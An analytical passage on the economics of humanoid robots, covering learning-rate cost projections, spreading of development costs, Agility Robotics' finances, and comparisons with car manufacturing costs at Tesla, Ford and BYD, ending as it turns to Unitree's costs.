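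The timetable is also tight. Agility plans to deliver the first Digit v5 robots to selected customers in the first half of 2027 and make the model generally available by the end of that year, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). To have 800 robots operating in 2027, it would probably have to place most of them with this one customer. Missing a milestone with that customer would delay the fees and the production volume that is supposed to make later robots cheaper.

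### Extrapolating to a billion robots a year

Some forecasts extend the cost curve far beyond any company's production plans. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could lead to very rapid industrial growth, with robots replacing most manual labour. They see control and cost as the two main barriers to capable robots, and expect progress in AI to solve the control problem and mass production to lower the cost.

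Their calculation starts from about 10,000 humanoids a year and an assumed 100,000 built so far. Raising output to a billion a year is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 16.6 doublings. They assume that cumulative output grows by the same factor and apply the 20% learning rate of solar panels:

remaining cost = 0.8^16.6 = 0.025

Costs would fall by about 97.5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000, so a comparable robot would end up at around $2,500. The assumed starting number of robots matters little. Counts of 13,000 robots for 2025 and 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026 suggest that the total was nearer 50,000 in late 2026, which would add only one more doubling. The learning rate matters far more, because a small difference in it compounds with each doubling.

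| Learning rate | Cost of a $100,000 robot after a 100-fold increase | After a 100,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50,000 | $17,000 |
| 15% | $34,000 | $6,700 |
| 20% | $23,000 | $2,500 |
| 25% | $15,000 | $840 |

For a factory, most of the benefit would come early. At a 20% learning rate, a hundredfold increase in production cuts the cost from $100,000 to $23,000. A price near that level would be low enough for many of the buyers in the break-even examples if the robot worked at half human pace. Humanoid.guide forecasts almost exactly the same percentage fall in the BOM, 77%, by 2045. The remaining thousandfold increase in production saves about another $20,000.

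Solar panels may be too favourable a comparison. Analysts choose them because they became so cheap, and a panel is a simple, repeated product whose basic function has not changed. A humanoid contains dozens of actuators, and makers are still changing what it has to do. Wright studied aircraft of a fixed design, but Agility's Digit v5 will have swappable hands, a payload of 50 pounds instead of 35, and new safety systems for working beside people, according to GeekWire. Some of what Agility learned from building earlier models will no longer apply. At a 20% learning rate, losing half of its accumulated experience would raise a maker's cost by 25%. If that happened after every doubling of accumulated production, the maker's cost would not fall over time.

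This objection is stronger against one company's forecast than against one for the whole industry, because an industry's long-run learning rate already includes many redesigns. A redesign can also remove expensive parts. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that robot makers could do some of their learning in simulation, without building anything.

Raw materials set a limit that experience in the robot factory cannot remove. Coal-fired electricity is a useful precedent. The cost of building power stations fell for decades, but the price of coal moved up and down with no lasting decline, so fuel came to limit how cheap the electricity could get. For a robot, Wright's law can include a fixed floor:

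cost = floor + (starting cost − floor) × remaining fraction

If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, 16.6 doublings would bring a robot's parts from $60,000 down to about $1,500. If $3,000 of the original cost is for materials such as aluminium, copper, magnets and plastics that never become cheaper, the parts would end up at $4,400, three times as much. A materials cost that low would hardly matter to a factory choosing between a robot and a worker. It would matter more if demand for a billion robots a year drove up the price of magnets. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a billion humanoids would be about ten times the number of cars built each year, but that a car is also about ten times heavier, so the total mass would be similar. This comparison is reassuring for steel or aluminium, but less so for rare earths, which make up a much higher proportion of a humanoid than of a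 car because a humanoid has so many motors.

Shortages of precision parts are a more immediate concern. A supplier of strain-wave gears needs dedicated tools, measuring equipment and long testing before customers trust a new production line, whereas electronics companies can add capacity quickly, according to McKinsey. If robot makers double their orders faster than these suppliers can grow, the price of the parts may rise even while the cost of making them falls. This would not change the unit cost that robots eventually reach, but it could add years to each doubling of production, and a company such as Agility would have to finance expensive robots in the meantime.

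## Research and development cost per robot

A robot's full cost is its unit cost plus a share of what the maker spends on designing the robot and its software:

full cost per robot = v + F ÷ Q

Here v is the unit cost, F is the development cost and Q is the number of robots over which it is spread. The table assumes a development cost of $1 billion and a constant unit cost of $50,000.

| Robots built | Development per robot | Full cost per robot |
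|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $51,000 |

Development cost per robot falls by 90% with each tenfold increase in volume, whereas a 20% learning rate cuts unit cost by only about 52%. At a few thousand robots, development can therefore cost more per robot than parts and assembly combined. Beyond 100,000 robots, further increases in volume reduce development cost per robot by little in absolute terms.

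### Agility's 2025 accounts

Agility is the only American humanoid specialist with public accounts. Crowe reported that it had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 and spent $111 million on operations, but $111 million of spending cannot produce a $140 million loss. According to GeekWire, the $111 million comes from figures that Agility released in June and described as preliminary and unaudited. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) gives the main lines of the Form S-4, which followed in September, and they add up to the $140 million loss.

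| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Net sales | $1.8 million |
| Cost of goods sold | −$4.5 million |
| Research and development | −$91.6 million |
| Sales, general and administrative costs | −$45.8 million |
| Operating loss | −$140.2 million |

The $140 million figure is correct. Agility's operating expenses were about $137 million, $26 million more than the June figure. The difference may be non-cash expenses such as shares given to employees, since Agility used only about $100 million of cash that year.

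Agility spent about 20 times as much on research and development as on the goods and services it sold. It sold five robots to one investor at $210,000 each. At that price, the year's $1.55 million of robot sales would represent about seven robots, and development spending would be about $13 million per robot.

That figure is a poor measure of what a Digit costs. Much of the 2025 spending was presumably for Digit v5, which was not yet on sale. The count of seven robots also excludes those that Agility built and kept, and Sankar estimates that it moved about $10 million of robots into its own fleet in 2025. The result also depends heavily on a few deliveries. Agility's sales fell by about 72% to $174,000 in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国版宇树，亏麻了* (2026), so the same calculation would give a far higher cost per robot even if development spending had not changed.

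A better estimate divides the spending by the number of robots that will benefit from it. If Agility spends $91.6 million a year on Digit v5 from 2025 to 2027, the total is about $275 million. The table shows this total divided by each fleet size in Agility's illustrative schedule.

| Digit v5 robots | Development per robot |
|---|---|
| 800 (planned for 2027) | $344,000 |
| 7,000 (2030) | $39,000 |
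| 25,000 (2035) | $11,000 |

The last row is probably too favourable, because Agility is unlikely to sell the same model until 2035. Development will not stop in 2027 either. If spending continued at the 2025 rate until 2030, development would cost $79,000 for each of the 7,000 robots.

Agility would have to sell about 860 robots or lease about 470 every year to cover research, sales and administration at the 2025 level. This assumes that, after direct costs, each sale leaves $160,000 and each lease leaves $295,000. Including assembly labour would raise the number of robots needed, and cheaper parts would lower it.

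Agility's illustrations leave out research and development spending. 智东西 notes that Agility's payback period for a leased robot is only the time until the robot's revenue exceeds the cost of its parts, and that the company's profit measure excludes research, sales and administration. On Sankar's figures, 55% of a leased robot's revenue remains after direct costs. Subtracting a $39,000 share of development costs would reduce this to 48%, and subtracting a $344,000 share would result in a loss.

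### Spending at other makers

Figure and Apptronik have not published their accounts, so the best public indication of their research and development spending is how much they have raised. OODA Loop's *This humanoid robotics company is going public* lists $1 billion for Figure in late 2025 and $935 million for Apptronik in 2026, along with roughly $735 million for AI2 Robotics, a Chinese maker of wheeled humanoids. This money pays for factories and for robots that customers lease, as well as for research and development.

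If Figure spent the whole $1 billion from its funding round on developing Figure 03, the development cost would be $2.9 million for each of the 350 robots it had delivered by April. Three years of production at its stated capacity of 12,000 a year would reduce that to $28,000 per robot. But Figure would have to sell 36,000 robots, nearly as many as the whole industry shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

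UBTECH's published accounts cover many products besides humanoids. The company lost 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, and sold 921 full-size humanoids, which brought in 590 million yuan together with related services. That is about 640,000 yuan, or more than $90,000, per robot. If UBTECH kept 40% (an invented figure) of that after production costs, it would have to sell about 1,300 more robots every half-year to break even.

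Research and development cost per robot depends on which robots are counted. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, while Frost & Sullivan credited it with more than 13,800 robots of all sizes. The cost of developing software that runs on all of them can be spread over nearly 13 times as many robots as the cost of developing a leg for the full-size model.

Tesla and Hyundai do not publish separate development costs for Optimus and Atlas. Both also spend heavily on car research, and some of it, such as work on motors and batteries, may help the robots. Even an analyst with full access to the accounts would have to decide how much of the shared cost to assign to the robots.

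### Sunk costs and prices

Money that a company has already spent and cannot get back is a sunk cost. It should not affect today's price, because no price can undo the spending. The company should choose the price that maximizes total revenue minus the unit cost of every robot sold.

The hypothetical company from the start of this report spent $60 million on development and can build each robot for $50,000. Suppose it could sell 1,000 robots at $80,000 or 3,000 at $65,000.

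| Price | Robots sold | Left after unit cost | Left after development |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 1,000 | $30 million | −$30 million |
| $65,000 | 3,000 | $45 million | −$15 million |

The lower price of $65,000 leaves the manufacturer $15 million better off, whether development cost $6 million or $600 million. But it is below the full cost of $70,000, so a manager who refused to sell below full cost would turn down orders that each bring in $15,000 more than the robot costs to build.

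If the company's next model also costs $60 million to develop, sales of the first will cover only $45 million of that. Someone else has to supply the other $15 million, or the company has to stop developing robots. Because the company hasn't yet spent the $60 million, it should go ahead only if it expects the new model to earn the money back, or to lead to a later one that will.

A company can sensibly sell robots below full cost for years if the price is above unit cost, because each sale then reduces its loss. If the price is below unit cost, each sale adds to the loss, and the company needs some other reason to sell, such as learning how to build the robot more cheaply. Agility was probably selling below unit cost in 2025, when its cost of goods sold was 2.5 times its sales.

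A robot's value to a factory does not depend on how much its maker spent developing it. If a half-speed robot is worth $95,000 to a factory, it is worth that much whether development cost $10 million or $10 billion.

### How long investors can cover the difference

Venture capital funds and other investors cover the gap between price and full cost because they expect later sales to repay them. The merger valued Agility at $2.5 billion, about 1,400 times its 2025 sales, so the valuation depended almost entirely on robots it had not yet built.

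Agility can sustain this gap only while its cash lasts. Its operations used about $86 million in cash in the first half of 2026, 虎嗅网 reports, or $172 million a year. Its net loss was $362 million, but much of that was share-based pay, which uses no cash. At $172 million a year, the $465 million it raised around the merger would last about 2.7 years, compared with four and a half at the 2025 rate. Some of the increase may be one-time costs of going public. But *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Agility will also use the money to launch Digit v5 and expand its factory, which would use it up sooner.

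After that, Agility could sell more shares. It had about 242 million after the merger, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics closes SPAC merger at $2.5B equity value* (2026). Raising another $172 million at $10 a share would leave the existing owners with about 93% of the company. At $5 a share they would keep about 88%, and they would face the same choice a year later. Investors can fund a company this way for a long time if they still believe in it, but as the share price falls, existing owners give up more of the company to raise the same amount.

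Some of Agility's investors have reasons to be patient. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and Foxconn among Agility's backers. Nvidia supplies Digit v5's main processors, so it earns money on each robot even if Agility does not. Amazon has tested Digit in its warehouses and might one day save labour with it. Tesla and Hyundai, as parent companies, can be more patient still. They could subsidise a robot from car profits without raising outside money, for as long as those profits last and their managers and shareholders accept the cost.

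A seller can subsidize a robot without lowering its listed price. Agility's 1,000-robot order comes from a related party, according to 智东西, and includes 453 warrants for each robot. Their value is uncertain. If each warrant gives the right to buy one current share for almost nothing, they are worth about $4,700 per robot at the merger's share price. If they are for pre-merger shares, each of which became 9.2 current shares, they could be worth up to $43,000 per robot, or about 14% of its fees over three years.

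A subsidised price benefits the buyer only while the maker survives. Before the merger, Agility's auditor expressed "substantial doubt" about whether the company could stay in business. A factory that buys a Digit for $200,000 needs Agility's software and maintenance for the next five years. If Agility failed after two years, the factory would have paid $100,000 a year instead of $40,000, unless someone else took over the support. Leasing avoids most of that loss, though the factory would still have to find another way to do the work.

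### Hardware design and AI

So far F has combined the costs of hardware and AI development, but the two behave differently. Most hardware design work applies to only one model. For example, Agility's engineers had to fit cycloidal gears and fast-charging batteries into Digit v5 and test them, and they will have to repeat much of that work when they design a different body.

AI development includes training the models that control the robot, collecting the data for them and paying for computing. It continues from year to year as customers want new tasks and competitors improve. Agility, for example, has opened a site in Fremont specifically for this work. In return, an improved model can go to every compatible robot in the fleet, including those that customers bought years ago. Separating the two gives:

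full cost over a robot's life = v + H ÷ Q + L × A ÷ N

H is the cost of designing one model, and Q is the number of robots built to that design. A is yearly spending on AI, N is the number of robots in operation, and L is a robot's life in years. Service is again left out. The table uses a design cost of $200 million, AI spending of $100 million a year, a five-year robot life and a five-year production run for each model. If output is steady, Q therefore equals N.

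| Robots in operation | Hardware design per robot | AI per robot over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

If the company replaced its model every two and a half years, the cost of hardware design would double to $40,000 per robot for a fleet of 10,000. The AI cost would stay at $50,000 per robot if both models ran the same software. But a new hand or arm may make some of the old training data less useful, so frequent redesigns can raise the AI cost too.

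Some spending on AI grows with the fleet. Each robot needs its own processor, which belongs in the bill of materials, and more robots need more people to supervise them. Adapting robots to each new site can also be expensive. For example, a second postal centre might need some of the on-site engineering that Robotera's robots needed at the first.

Development cost per robot also depends on how many different tasks the robots do. If teaching a new task costs $1 million, a maker with 1,000 robots spends $1,000 per robot when they all do the same task, but $50,000 per robot when they are spread evenly over 50 tasks. This favours makers that begin with a narrow range of work, as Agility has done with moving boxes. Its robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 of them at one GXO warehouse. A general-purpose robot becomes economical across many small jobs only when new tasks cost much less to teach,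 or when the fleet is large enough for each job to use many robots.

The cost of developing capability is therefore largely fixed, so the cost per robot falls as volume rises. In the earlier break-even example, raising a robot's speed by ten percentage points of human pace was worth $61,000 to the buyer over the robot's life. The table shows what a software improvement of that size would be worth across the fleets in Agility's schedule.

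| Robots that receive the improvement | Value to customers |
|---|---|
| 800 | $49 million |
| 7,000 | $427 million |
| 25,000 | $1.5 billion |

At $100 million, the improvement would be a poor investment for a company with 800 robots and probably a good one for a company with 7,000. The maker would capture only part of the value, through higher prices or more sales, and it cannot be sure in advance that spending $100 million will produce a ten-point gain. Hardware improvements benefit less from volume because each robot needs its own parts. Better hands that added $10,000 to each robot would cost $8 million for 800 robots and $250 million for 25,000, before any bulk discount. A small maker may therefore do better to buy better parts, and a large one to develop better software.

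Low sales can keep a robot both expensive and limited, since a maker that sells few robots cannot recover the cost of the AI that would make factories want more of them. Outside suppliers can reduce this problem. Nvidia's Halos software, which Agility uses in Digit v5, includes algorithms that help robots avoid hazards, and Nvidia can spread its cost over every company that adopts it. If ten makers with 10,000 robots each developed the same $1 billion model separately, it would cost $100,000 per robot. If they all bought it from one supplier that recovered only its costs, it would cost $10,000 per robot, but no maker would gain an advantage because its competitors could buy the same model.

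## How a mass-produced car reaches its cost

Cars are the usual comparison for what humanoids could one day cost. Both contain motors, gears, a battery, sensors and computers, yet ordinary households can afford a car. Carmakers also spend billions on development and factories, but they spread that cost over far more units than humanoid makers do.

### From factory cost to retail price

Tesla is a useful example because it makes both cars and humanoids. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the third quarter of 2026 and took in $20.56 billion from its automotive business. Of that, $113 million came from regulatory credits, which Tesla sells to carmakers that miss emissions targets. Without the credits, revenue was about $42,000 per car. The gross margin on that revenue was 18.1%, so each car cost about $34,400 to produce. Both per-car figures are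 approximate because the revenue includes some software subscriptions and leases.

Tesla's cost per car has changed little since early 2025. On a January 2025 call, its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, put the figure just below $35,000 (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*).

Tesla's quarterly figures do not divide this cost into parts, labour and machinery. The table shows how the price of a hypothetical $30,000 car might break down, using round, assumed amounts for a mass-market car sold through dealers.

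| Part of the price | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and bought-in parts | $17,500 | 58% |
| Assembly labour | $2,500 | 8% |
| **Direct manufacturing cost** | **$20,000** | **67%** |
| Depreciation and upkeep of plant and tooling | $2,000 | 7% |
| Research and development | $1,200 | 4% |
| Warranty | $700 | 2% |
| Administration | $1,600 | 5% |
| Transport, marketing and dealers | $3,000 | 10% |
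| Carmaker's profit | $1,500 | 5% |
| **Retail price** | **$30,000** | **100%** |

Bought-in parts are the largest cost because carmakers buy so much of the car from other companies. The prices of those parts include the suppliers' labour, machinery and profit, so labour's share of the whole car is larger than the 8% for assembly. Unit cost is broader than direct manufacturing cost because it also includes factory overhead. Tesla's $34,400 is a unit cost, and Taneja's remarks show that it includes depreciation.

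### The multiplier that US regulators use

American regulators have to estimate how much a new rule, such as a fuel-economy standard, will add to the price of a car. They start with the direct manufacturing cost of the technology a carmaker would need. One way to find it is a teardown, in which engineers take a part to pieces and estimate the cost of making each piece. To convert that cost into a retail price, the regulators can multiply it by the retail price equivalent (RPE):

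retail price = direct manufacturing cost × RPE

The imaginary car has an RPE of $30,000 ÷ $20,000, or 1.5, which is about the historical value for American cars.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also commissioned work on a second figure, the indirect cost multiplier, in RTI International's *Automobile Industry Retail Price Equivalent and Indirect Cost Multipliers*. This multiplier includes only the indirect costs that a particular change adds, although people often use its name interchangeably with the RPE. A more efficient engine may need extra research and cause more warranty claims, but the carmaker does not need more dealers to sell it. According to NADA, the American car dealers' association, regulators adopted this method because they believed the RPE overstated the cost of almost every technology they considered. A humanoid is a whole new product and its maker has to pay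 every indirect cost, so the RPE is the better guide.

At an RPE of 1.5, a robot with $20,000 of direct manufacturing cost would sell for $30,000. Agility's $20,000 deployment fee would bring the factory's total to $50,000, which is the most it could spend on a half-speed robot in the earlier example and still recover its money within two years. An RPE of 1.4 or 1.6 would change the robot's price by only $2,000.

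The number of robots sold matters more, because an RPE of 1.5 assumes that the maker can spread its indirect costs as widely as a carmaker does. Developing Digit v5 would alone cost about $39,000 per robot if spread over 7,000 robots. If each robot cost $20,000 to manufacture, its price would have to be at least $59,000, almost three times the manufacturing cost, before any warranty, sales cost or profit. With 25,000 robots, that minimum would fall to $31,000. A humanoid maker could save some of the $3,000 that the imaginary carmaker spends on transport, marketing and dealers by selling directly to factories, but this would offset little of the difference.

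### A car and a humanoid side by side

The table compares a Tesla car with a humanoid. Optimus provides the robot figures where they exist, and other makers provide the rest.

| | Tesla car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | about 1,900 kg | 57 kg (Optimus) |
| Number of parts | about 30,000 | about 10,000 (Optimus) |
| Unit cost | $34,400 | more than $60,000 (Counterpoint's estimate for Optimus V3) |
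| Cost per kilogram | $18 | $1,050 |
| Assembly labour | roughly 10–30 hours | roughly 50–150 hours (several makers) |
| Yearly volume per platform | 1.8 million (Model 3 and Model Y, at the third-quarter rate) | 5,716 (all Unitree humanoids, 2025) |
| Development cost per unit | at most $5,700 | $11,000–344,000 (Digit v5) |

*成本3万美元顶一辆车 特斯拉人形机器人擎天柱预计明年交付* (快科技, 2026) gives the mass of Optimus, and *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) gives its part count. The car's mass, part count and labour are typical industry figures, and the part count includes every screw. Companies count parts and labour hours differently, so those two rows are rough. Tesla's development cost per car is an upper limit because it is all the company's research spending for the quarter, including work on AI and robots, divided by the number of cars delivered.

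A Tesla car costs $18 a kilogram, and Optimus costs about 58 times as much per kilogram. At the car's cost per kilogram, the robot would cost about $1,000.

Raw materials explain little of this. Suppose Optimus contains 25 kg of aluminium at $5 a kilogram, 7 kg of PEEK at $100, 14 kg of steel and copper at an average of $10, and 2 kg of magnets at $100. Its battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $230 at $100 per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $1,400, or just over 2% of the robot's estimated cost. The weights and prices are assumptions, but even if the materials cost twice as much, they would account for less than 5%.

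The money goes mostly into turning the materials into precise parts. A strain-wave gear may contain a dollar's worth of steel and sell for several hundred dollars. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, whereas an electric car needs one or two drive motors. (It also has dozens of small motors for windows, seats and mirrors, but these are simple and cheap.)

Low volume explains much of the rest. If the unit cost of Tesla's Optimus fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a hundredfold increase, for example from 10,000 robots to a million, would cut the cost from $60,000 to about $13,600, or $239 a kilogram. On this assumption, low volume accounts for a factor of about 4.4 in the 58-fold difference. Everything else, chiefly the larger number of precise parts in each kilogram, accounts for a factor of about 13. If unit cost fell by 10% with each doubling instead,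 low volume would account for a factor of only 2.

### How cars became cheap

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, with a touring version at $850. The table gives approximate output and the price of that version.

| Period | Cars built | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 11,000 | $850 |
| 1912–13 | 168,000 | $600 |
| 1916–17 | 785,000 | $360 |
| 1925 | 1.9 million | $290 |

The price of Ford's car had already fallen by about 30% when the company began using a moving assembly line for the chassis in late 1913. Those savings came from higher output, interchangeable parts and machine tools that each made a single part. The moving line, the best-known reason for the fall in price, then cut the time needed to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours to about one and a half. Humanoid makers may also get their early savings from higher output and better ways of making parts, since parts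 account for far more of a robot's cost than assembly does.

Between 1909 and 1925, cumulative production of the Model T doubled about ten times. The price fell by about 10% with each doubling, or about 15% after inflation. These are prices rather than costs, and Ford accepted a smaller profit on each car to sell more. Ford also kept the basic design for almost 20 years. When it replaced the Model T in 1927, it had to close its main plant for about six months to install new machinery. A humanoid maker that redesigns its robot every year or two cannot yet invest in machinery as specialised as Ford's.

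Carmakers later began building different bodies on shared platforms, which are sets of common parts such as the floor, suspension and electrical system. This let them offer many models while keeping the savings from high volume. Volkswagen, for instance, builds the VW Golf, the Audi A3 and the Škoda Octavia on one platform.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells five models, each at 200,000 a year for six years, or 6 million cars in all. If it develops each model separately for $1.5 billion, development costs $1,250 per car. If it spends $1 billion on a shared platform and $500 million on each model, development costs about $580 per car. The shared parts are also made in five times the volume, which makes each one cheaper to produce. Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y share many parts and made up 98% of the cars it built in the third quarter of 2026.

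Suppliers extend the savings from high volume by selling to several carmakers. A first-tier supplier sells complete systems, such as seats or brakes. It buys components from second-tier suppliers, which buy castings and materials from a third tier. A company that makes seat motors can sell them to several seat manufacturers, each of which serves several carmakers. If the tooling for a part costs $10 million, it adds $20 to each part when one carmaker buys 500,000, but $2 when ten carmakers each buy that many.

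Tesla benefited from this system when it started making cars. In a 2026 call with investors, transcribed by AllMind, Musk said that electric cars could use existing suppliers for everything outside the electric drive system, such as wheels and mirrors, but that "everything on the robot is new". He expects Optimus to be the hardest product Tesla has had to mass-produce. In the January 2025 call, he said that Tesla had tried existing motors, actuators and sensors in Optimus and that none of them worked at any price. Other makers have managed to adapt standard motors, so Tesla's difficulty partly reflects its own design choices. But McKinsey also finds that no supplier sells finished humanoid actuators ready to install, as engine suppliers do with engines for cars.

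The Chinese carmaker BYD instead made many of its own parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the strategy to 1994, when BYD began as a maker of battery cells. Batteries later made up 30 to 40% of the parts cost of an electric car, so BYD already made the most expensive component when it launched its first battery-only car, the e6, in October 2011. Chinese buyers bought only 8,159 electric cars that year.

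BYD went on to make its own motors, power electronics, transmissions and bodies. It makes about 75% of its Seal model in-house. Its biggest advance was the Blade battery, introduced in 2020, which packs cells of a cheap and safe type more tightly. Earlier batteries of this type took up too much space to give a family car enough range. BYD's sales of electric cars rose from 189,000 in 2020 to 600,000 in 2021. The Chinese market also more than doubled that year, so the new battery explains only part of the increase. In 2025, BYD overtook Tesla as the largest maker of battery-only cars.

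In-house production helped BYD because the company had enough sales to pay for the factories. It had sold batteries to electronics companies for years before it needed them for electric cars, and it could spread the cost of a battery plant over hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Outside suppliers also developed around BYD and still make some of the battery materials, motors and cooling parts. A humanoid maker that builds its own actuators for a few thousand robots has far fewer units over which to spread the cost of its factories.

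BYD introduced its small Seagull for about $11,000 in 2023, and newer versions cost less than $8,000 in China. The car weighs about 1,200 kg, so the newer versions sell for less than $7 a kilogram. Unitree's G1 robot weighs about 35 kg, and its parts cost an estimated $8,976, more than the price of a newer Seagull.

### The argument that a humanoid must cost less than a car

Elon Musk has argued for years that Optimus will be cheaper than a car because it is smaller and simpler. His figures have changed several times, and some are for Tesla's costs while others are for the price to customers.

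| Date | Musk's statement |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | Optimus will cost less than a car |
| Later in 2022 | Less than about $20,000 |
| March 2024 | Less than half the cost of a car |
| June 2024 | About $10,000 to build at high volume |
| January 2025 | Less than $20,000 to produce, at more than 1 million a year |
| November 2026 | About $30,000 at first, later about $20,000 |

The first three statements appear in Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, and the fourth in Electrek. The newest comes from an investment conference. According to 新闻眼 (2026), in *马斯克：特斯拉Optimus机器人考虑只租不卖，生产力是人类的5倍*, Musk agreed there that Optimus would eventually cost less to make than a car, but he expected the cost to be similar at first. He added that Tesla would probably lease the robot rather than sell it. The long-term target is therefore about the same as in 2022. If $20,000 covered only direct manufacturing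 cost, the regulators' multiplier would give a price of $30,000, but Musk says the market will set the price.

Musk explained his reasoning most fully in January 2025. He argued that Optimus has much less total mass and complexity than a car, so it should cost about half as much if produced at the same volume as the Model Y, more than a million a year. This is true only if mass and complexity determine cost when volumes are equal, and if Tesla reaches such volumes.

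Mass alone is a poor guide to cost. A two-seat helicopter weighs much less than a family car but costs several hundred thousand dollars, because manufacturers build few of them and every critical part needs certification. Musk accepted part of this objection in March 2024, when he wrote that the complexity per unit of mass is "much higher" for a humanoid.

The number of parts is a better measure. Assuming it has 30,000 parts, a Tesla car costs about $1.15 per part. At the same rate, the 10,000 parts in Optimus would cost about $11,500. The $20,000 target allows $2 per part, 74% more than in the car. Today's estimated cost is more than $6 per part. Precise joints could explain a higher average, but they need not keep it at five times the car's. Carmakers already pay little for fuel injectors and bearings made to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, because suppliers make them by the million.

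A $20,000 robot would still need very cheap actuators. If they made up half its cost, Tesla could spend $10,000 on 78 of them, an average of $128 each. If the 50 small hand actuators cost $50 each, $7,500 would remain for the 28 in the body, or about $270 each. For a $60,000 robot, the same method gives roughly $700 to $1,100 per body actuator if each hand actuator costs $100, so the price of a body actuator would have to fall by 60 to 75%.

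A fall from $60,000 to $20,000 is possible. If cumulative production rises a hundredfold, Tesla would need a learning rate of about 15%, which is similar to Ford's with the Model T and below the usual assumption of 20%. Musk's argument is therefore reasonable for a robot that sells in the millions, provided that its design becomes stable enough for specialised machinery.

The initial target of $30,000 is harder to meet because Tesla has less time. At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative production must grow almost ninefold to halve the cost. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy". If Tesla had built 2,000 robots before those for the academy, the academy's robots could provide that increase. But Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it has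 built, and it is still changing the hands and the custom gears.

### Working hours, safety and demand

A factory robot has to run for many more hours than a family car. Musk estimates that people use a car for about ten hours a week, or 520 hours a year. The robot in the break-even examples works 4,000 hours a year. Over five years it would run for 20,000 hours, compared with 7,800 for a car that lasts 15 years. At an average of 50 km/h, a car would cover a million kilometres in 20,000 hours.

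Longer use also lowers the purchase cost per hour. A $30,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $1.50 an hour before servicing, whereas a Tesla car that lasts 7,800 hours costs about $4.40. A buyer could therefore pay more for a durable robot than for a car. Taxi companies already run ordinary cars for several thousand hours a year by servicing them more often, so a machine need not cost several times more to withstand heavy use.

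Optimus has not yet shown that kind of durability. Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use, according to Lambert. If a $30,000 robot lasted only a month at 4,000 hours a year, it would cost $90 per hour of work, about three times Agility's $30.50 wage. The hands are the main difficulty because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant contact. Hands may wear out in less than a year of heavy use, and car owners don't expect to replace any comparably expensive part that often.

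快科技 reports that Musk also expects Optimus to be five times as productive as a person. A robot that worked at human pace for all 168 hours in a week would do 4.2 times as much as a person who works 40. To reach five times, it would have to work about 20% faster than a person and never stop for charging or repairs. No current humanoid comes close to that output, though one that achieved it would be a bargain even at today's estimated cost.

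Safety certification adds a fixed cost for tests and paperwork, which high volume would spread over many robots, as it does for carmakers' crash tests and approvals. Safety hardware adds to the cost of every robot, though higher volume would make the parts cheaper. A car in trouble can usually brake to a stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. In the 2026 call, Musk described having to carry out a broken 70 kg robot "like a body". A humanoid that works beside people without a fence may need backup sensors, brakes and computers, and McKinsey expects that suppliers will have to design for such redundancy.

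Demand is the weakest part of the comparison. Ford could cut the price of the Model T knowing that millions of people wanted a car and could not afford one. Musk told investors in January 2025 that demand for Optimus would "not be a problem even at a high price". The Miami Herald doubts that many people want a $30,000 humanoid. It seems to be referring to consumers, whereas Tesla plans to start with industrial customers. But factories have not shown much demand either. 易 notes that Tesla's third-quarter 2026 report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

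Tesla is building for car-like volumes anyway. It has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. That is more than the listed capacity of its Shanghai car plant, over 950,000 a year, and about 20 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expected the whole industry to ship in 2026. Musk expects the line to need at least another year to reach full speed. His timetable for the first outside deliveries has already slipped from the second half of 2026 to around the end of 2027. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, reports that in December 2026 Musk again said he expected production at scale in the last quarter of 2027 but did not say how many robots that meant.

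If a robot production line and its tooling cost $5 billion (an invented figure) and lasted five years, they would add $1,000 to the cost of each robot at a million robots a year, and $20,000 at 50,000 a year. A robot that would cost $20,000 at the higher volume would then cost at least $39,000 at the lower one, more than a Tesla car, even if its parts cost the same.

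## Why Chinese humanoids cost less

Unitree's humanoids cost an average of 61,300 yuan each to produce in 2025, or about $8,800 at 7 yuan to the dollar. That is less than half of the $20,000 Tesla is aiming for with Optimus, and Unitree achieved it while building only a few thousand robots a year rather than a million. Most of Unitree's humanoids are smaller and weaker than Optimus. Unitree's prospectus is better evidence than any outside estimate because it gives audited sales and costs for humanoids alone.

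### What the fall in price consists of

The unit costs in the table are the cost of the humanoids sold each year divided by their number.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
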